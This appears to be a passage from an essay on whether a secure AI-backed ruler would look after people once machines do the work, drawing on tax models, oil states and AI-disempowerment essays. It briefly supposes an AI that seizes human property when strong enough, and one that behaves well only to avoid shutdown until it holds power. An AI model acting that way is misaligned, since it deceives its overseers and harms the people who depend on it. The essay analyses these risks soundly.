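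People also have to be worth trading with. In Sytsma's model, where AI can do every human job, people keep their economic value only through what they own, and their property is safe only if AI systems respect it. An AI system that no longer needed human workers and was strong enough to ignore the courts would lose nothing in trade by taking that property. Millidge has the same worry about people who live on their capital. Contracts and property rights might therefore work best while both sides still need each other. They might also have to become so embedded in dealings among AI systems that no system could safely break them.

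## Whether a secure AI-backed ruler would gain from people's welfare

Olson's rancher waters his cattle because he lives off the herd. If he could grow beef in a tank, he would have no reason to pay for water, however safe he felt and however far ahead he planned. Premise 6, that a secure winner's planning benefits those it rules, faces the same problem if machines come to do most of the work. Thompson's patient AI, for example, would have no reason to keep people producing if it could make what it wants itself with fewer resources.

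### When machines do the work

In the earlier tax example, potential income was 40√G, and the ruler did best by taxing half of income and spending 25 coins on public goods. Suppose machines now do most jobs better, so people produce only a fraction, s, of what they used to from the same public goods. Potential income from human work is then s × 40√G.

The ruler's best tax rate is still one half, since s reduces the revenue from every rate in the same proportion. His net gain from his people is 10s√G − G. One more coin of spending brings him 5s/√G coins, so he stops spending more when that return falls to one coin, at G = 25s².

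| Productivity of people (s) | Ruler's best spending | Left to the people | Left to them if he still spent 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5 |

When people's work becomes worth a tenth as much, the ruler cuts his spending on them to a hundredth, although he is as patient and secure as before. They end up a hundred times poorer, because the fall in the value of their work makes them ten times poorer and his spending cut makes them ten times poorer again.

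The example assumes that only people use the public goods. Real machines also need roads, electricity and protection from thieves, though not primary schools or maternity wards. If they needed enough of the same goods as people, the ruler might keep spending 25 to supply them, and people would be left with the larger amounts in the last column.

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), argues that states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, usually as taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. AI that could replace all human labour would remove the first reason. Drago and Laine argue that customers' preference for humans would not protect jobs such as teaching, because parents may well want human teachers, but nobody in power would gain by paying for the school.

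### When machines do the fighting

Governments also need people as soldiers, police and officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that this dependence restrains even dictators. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats its soldiers' families may have nobody to defend it. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance could let the government stop protests before they start.

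In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) compares a future elite with feudal lords. A lord specialised in violence and could not grow his own food, so he protected the peasants who grew it. He also needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some wealth and power to democratic states, partly because riots and strikes threatened them and their factories. Carvalho argues that owners of advanced AI and robots would need neither peasants nor workers, so they would have no material interest in whether other people were healthy, productive or well off.

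Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which then grow the family's food and clean its house. The family no longer sells cars or pays wages, so the state has few transactions left to tax. He presents this future as unlikely but catastrophic. His main economic remedy is competition policy that stops a few firms from gaining control of the economy, so he would be unlikely to welcome a single winner.

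According to these arguments, premise 4, that the winner is secure, conflicts with premise 6. A ruler with an AI army and bureaucracy would not have to fear human soldiers and officials, but he would not have to keep them fed and loyal either. If he still needed millions of people to work and fight for him, he would have Olson's reason to look after them, but they could still bring him down.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if nobody wins. States that rely on human workers and soldiers may fall behind states that don't, so competition alone could push governments to replace people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people still did much of the work, s might stay high and rulers would still need them.

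### States that live on oil

Some rulers already get most of their money from a resource such as oil rather than from their people's work. Political scientists call their countries rentier states. Drago and Laine use these states as a guide to what AI might do to governments, as do Kulveit and colleagues.

Oil-rich autocracies vary a great deal in how well their people live. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades from the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for a tax on AI, groups Oman with countries where most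 citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Oman's ruler in the 1960s, Sultan Said, spent almost nothing on his people even after the discovery of oil. His 1968 budget gave 75 per cent to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He thought schools bred rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". By then a Marxist movement in the south wanted to overthrow him, and the country's poverty was one of its main grievances. When a second group attacked targets on the capital's side of the country in 1970, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. Qaboos wanted development in order to prevent a revolution. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and army spending also grew.

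Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern worldwide. In the 15 years after a movement began seriously threatening to take over the central government, oil-rich countries had secondary-school enrolment 15 percentage points higher than similar oil-rich countries without such a threat. Access to health care and education also became more equal. They found no consistent improvement where the rebels wanted only to break away, or where the country had little oil. Rulers with oil had the money to be generous, and were motivated to spend it when they risked losing the whole country.

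This counts against the argument about AI, because the rulers who did most for their people felt threatened. However, Eibl and Hertog acknowledge that a country's circumstances may cause both the rebellion and later changes in welfare. They also did not test whether oil rulers who face no threat treat people worse than rulers without oil.

Researchers disagree about how much harm oil does. Many studies find worse health and schooling in oil states, but Eibl and Hertog explain that most of them compare oil states with equally rich countries that have no oil. Oil can raise a country's income long before its schools catch up, so this comparison makes it look as if oil left the country worse off. A few studies that try to avoid this problem find that oil improves people's lives.

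Researchers also disagree about whether oil keeps autocrats in power. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) finds robust evidence that it does. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2007) tracks individual countries over time and finds no such effect. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2012) replies that this finding may hold for the years before the 1970s but not for those since about 1980. In the 1970s, governments in developing countries took over oil income that foreign companies had kept. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil income can make a ruler both safer and less dependent on his people.

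Qaboos kept up the spending after defeating the rebels in the mid-1970s. This is the oil comparison's strongest support for premise 6, since a ruler who had become much safer continued to treat people well. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them would give opponents a cause to rally around. But a ruler who could detect and crush any opposition need not worry about that. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to put rulers in this position, so they doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people for long.

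Norway is the other famous exception. Drago and Laine say its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and they credit this success to the strong democracy and honest civil service Norway had before it found oil. Simon Lermen replies in a comment on the essays that Norway differs from a country like the Congo in too many ways for the comparison to prove this. Even if good institutions were the cause, Norway would be weak support for premise 6, because Norwegian voters can dismiss a government that keeps the oil money for itself.

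AI also differs from oil. Oil runs out, which gives a far-sighted sultan a reason to train his people for other work, and he still needs human guards. An AI developer with strong rivals has to keep spending to stay ahead, so it cannot simply collect rent. A winner with no rivals could. Consolidation would therefore make AI more like oil, but the remaining differences would mostly be bad for people, because the winner would not need human guards or have to prepare for its source of income to run out.

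### Three kinds of far-sightedness

People call a ruler far-sighted if he saves resources for later, invests in things that will be productive for many years, or looks after his subjects' future. Olson's rancher does all three when he waters his herd, because the cattle are his savings, his capital and his subjects. Similarly, a ruler who relies on human workers may both invest and look after his subjects when he builds a school. Once machines do the work, he can save and invest without doing anything for his subjects.

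Sultan Said was far-sighted in the first sense. He was determined to keep his country out of debt, and did so partly by refusing to build schools and hospitals. An AI-backed ruler might similarly conserve forests and minerals for a thousand years while driving out the villagers who use them. He might also keep people alive in case they proved useful one day, but a few thousand on a reserve would be enough for that.

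Investment can put a patient ruler in conflict with his subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that farmers in a valley pay 5 coins a year in tax. For 100 coins, the ruler could evict them and cover the valley with solar panels for his machines, which would bring him 15 coins a year. He discounts future income at 3 per cent a year.

If he has a 20 per cent chance each year of losing power, the extra 10 coins a year are worth only 10/0.23, or about 43 coins now, so he leaves the farmers alone. If he is perfectly secure, the extra income is worth 10/0.03, or about 333 coins, so he evicts the farmers. Greater patience also favours eviction. A secure ruler with a time preference of 15 per cent, rather than 3, would value the extra income at only about 67 coins and leave the valley as it is.

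The insecure ruler in the earlier example seized the mill because he would not be in power to collect its tax. In this example, the same short horizon leads him to spare the farmers, since he would lose power before he could use the panels. A longer horizon makes a ruler more willing to pay now for income later, so whether it helps people depends on whether the best investment requires them.

An AI-backed ruler might not need soldiers to take resources from people. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Total output could keep growing while food and housing became too expensive for most people. Drago and Laine add that powerful people and states will have large projects of their own, such as gaining territory or colonising Mars. Such projects can take generations of planning without requiring anything from taxpayers.

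### What people might still produce or own

The example with 25s² assumes that AI makes people less productive, but for some time it may make them more productive. In the main version of the model in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), automation raises wages even though workers receive a smaller share of total income. The ruler in the tax example cares about how much his spending brings in, so the workers' smaller share would not deter him. If AI tools made people 50% more productive, s would be 1.5 and he would raise his spending on them from 25 to 56.25.

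This reply is good as long as machines still need human help with something important. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a path on which wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. People may also become less useful because they expect to be replaced. Carvalho gives the example of a student who reads that AI beats 85 per cent of human programmers and decides not to learn programming. A ruler who closes schools because people produce little makes them produce still less, which gives him less reason to reopen the schools. Premise 6 is about a winner who may rule for centuries, so a few decades of higher wages would not be enough to support the premise.

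*AI and the Economy* (2026) argues more optimistically that AI makes the economy grow and raises government revenue, which can then pay for better schools, courts and hospitals. This could well happen in a country where voters choose the government. But the argument shows only that a ruler could afford these things, as Sultan Said could, not that the ruler would provide them.

People who can no longer earn wages might live on shares in the companies that own the machines. Drago and Laine's best case is a world like a much richer and more unequal Norway, where even those with little have a high standard of living. But a secure ruler whose AI systems ran the factories and built new ones could seize the shares without losing any output.

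People could also lose ownership gradually, without any seizure. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that pays licence fees to a foreign owner of AI. The owner reinvests the fees and slowly buys up the country's capital. A levy on AI revenue, or a tax that applies to the licence fee, can slow this. The size of the fee is an assumption, so the simulation illustrates how ownership could move abroad but does not predict how fast.

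The government could instead tax the machines and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the state, while the state would no longer depend on them. It would not need to keep them working to raise revenue, and it could threaten to withhold their income.

### When law and trade are cheaper than seizure

A much stronger power may still leave weaker neighbours alone because attacking them costs more than it brings in. In the valley example, a secure ruler would not evict the farmers if their resistance raised the cost of clearing the valley above 333 coins. He would also have no reason to fight them if he could put his panels in an empty desert.

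Salib and Goldstein's proposal for giving AI systems legal rights relies on a similar calculation. A ruler can also buy peace by sharing wealth. Cordella and Onder (2020) find in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while a small share can trigger it. A ruler who still worried about violence might therefore do better to give away a large share than a small one.

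Trade can continue even if machines are better than people at everything, because it may be worth leaving some tasks to people if machines have more valuable work to do. But this shows only that both sides can gain from trade while people keep their land and energy. The farmers in the valley do useful work and pay 5 coins a year to keep doing it, but the ruler evicts them because panels on the same land would bring in 15.

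What protects people may also weaken over time. A robot army would make evictions easier, and the empty deserts might eventually fill up with panels. A ruler who expected to live forever would have reason to wait for this and then take the valley. So his patience could lead him to treat people well for a long time, but it would not make their future secure.

If a coalition wins, its members may need property law to deal with each other. They might hesitate to rob ordinary people because each member could wonder whether it would be robbed next. This would protect people better than any single ruler's promise, but it depends on the members seeing ordinary people's property as similar to their own. Slave-owning societies often protected citizens' property carefully while treating other human beings as property.

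### A ruler who cares about people

A ruler may also want people to do well for their own sake, as the ruler in Kammas and Sarantides's model partly does. When people produce nothing he needs and cannot threaten him, this concern may be his only remaining reason to spend money on them.

A ruler who cared only a little about his people could still leave them better off if machines made him very rich. Suppose the machines bring him 100,000 coins a year and he gives his people a thousandth of that. They receive 100 coins, twice what they kept under the ruler who needed their work.

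Security would make it easier for a ruler who cared about people to help them. Drago and Laine think a state that taxed AI to give everyone a basic income could fall behind states that spent the money on more AI. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect competition to displace leaders who insist on keeping people involved. A secure winner would be free from this pressure and could treat people well without falling behind, which is an advantage over a race. But a winner who wanted to cover every valley with solar panels would be just as free to do so. Whether people benefited would depend on the ruler's goals, since security would only make him better able to pursue them.

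People's welfare would then depend mostly on what kind of ruler wins. Drago and Laine give three reasons why states have come to treat people better over the past few centuries: more humane moral ideas, greater wealth, and the state's need for free and educated workers. They expect AI to increase wealth and remove the need for workers, but are unsure how it will affect moral ideas. Carvalho is more pessimistic and thinks rich families served entirely by robots would seldom meet anyone else and would lose the sense of belonging to the same society. His prediction is speculative, and people sometimes make large sacrifices for strangers they will never meet.

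If an AI system rules, its concern for people will depend on whether its developers managed to instill it, and they may not be able to tell. An AI trained to be helpful while people can still switch it off may care about them, or it may have learned that behaving well keeps it running. Its behavior would look the same in either case until it was secure in power, and by then nobody could correct a mistake.
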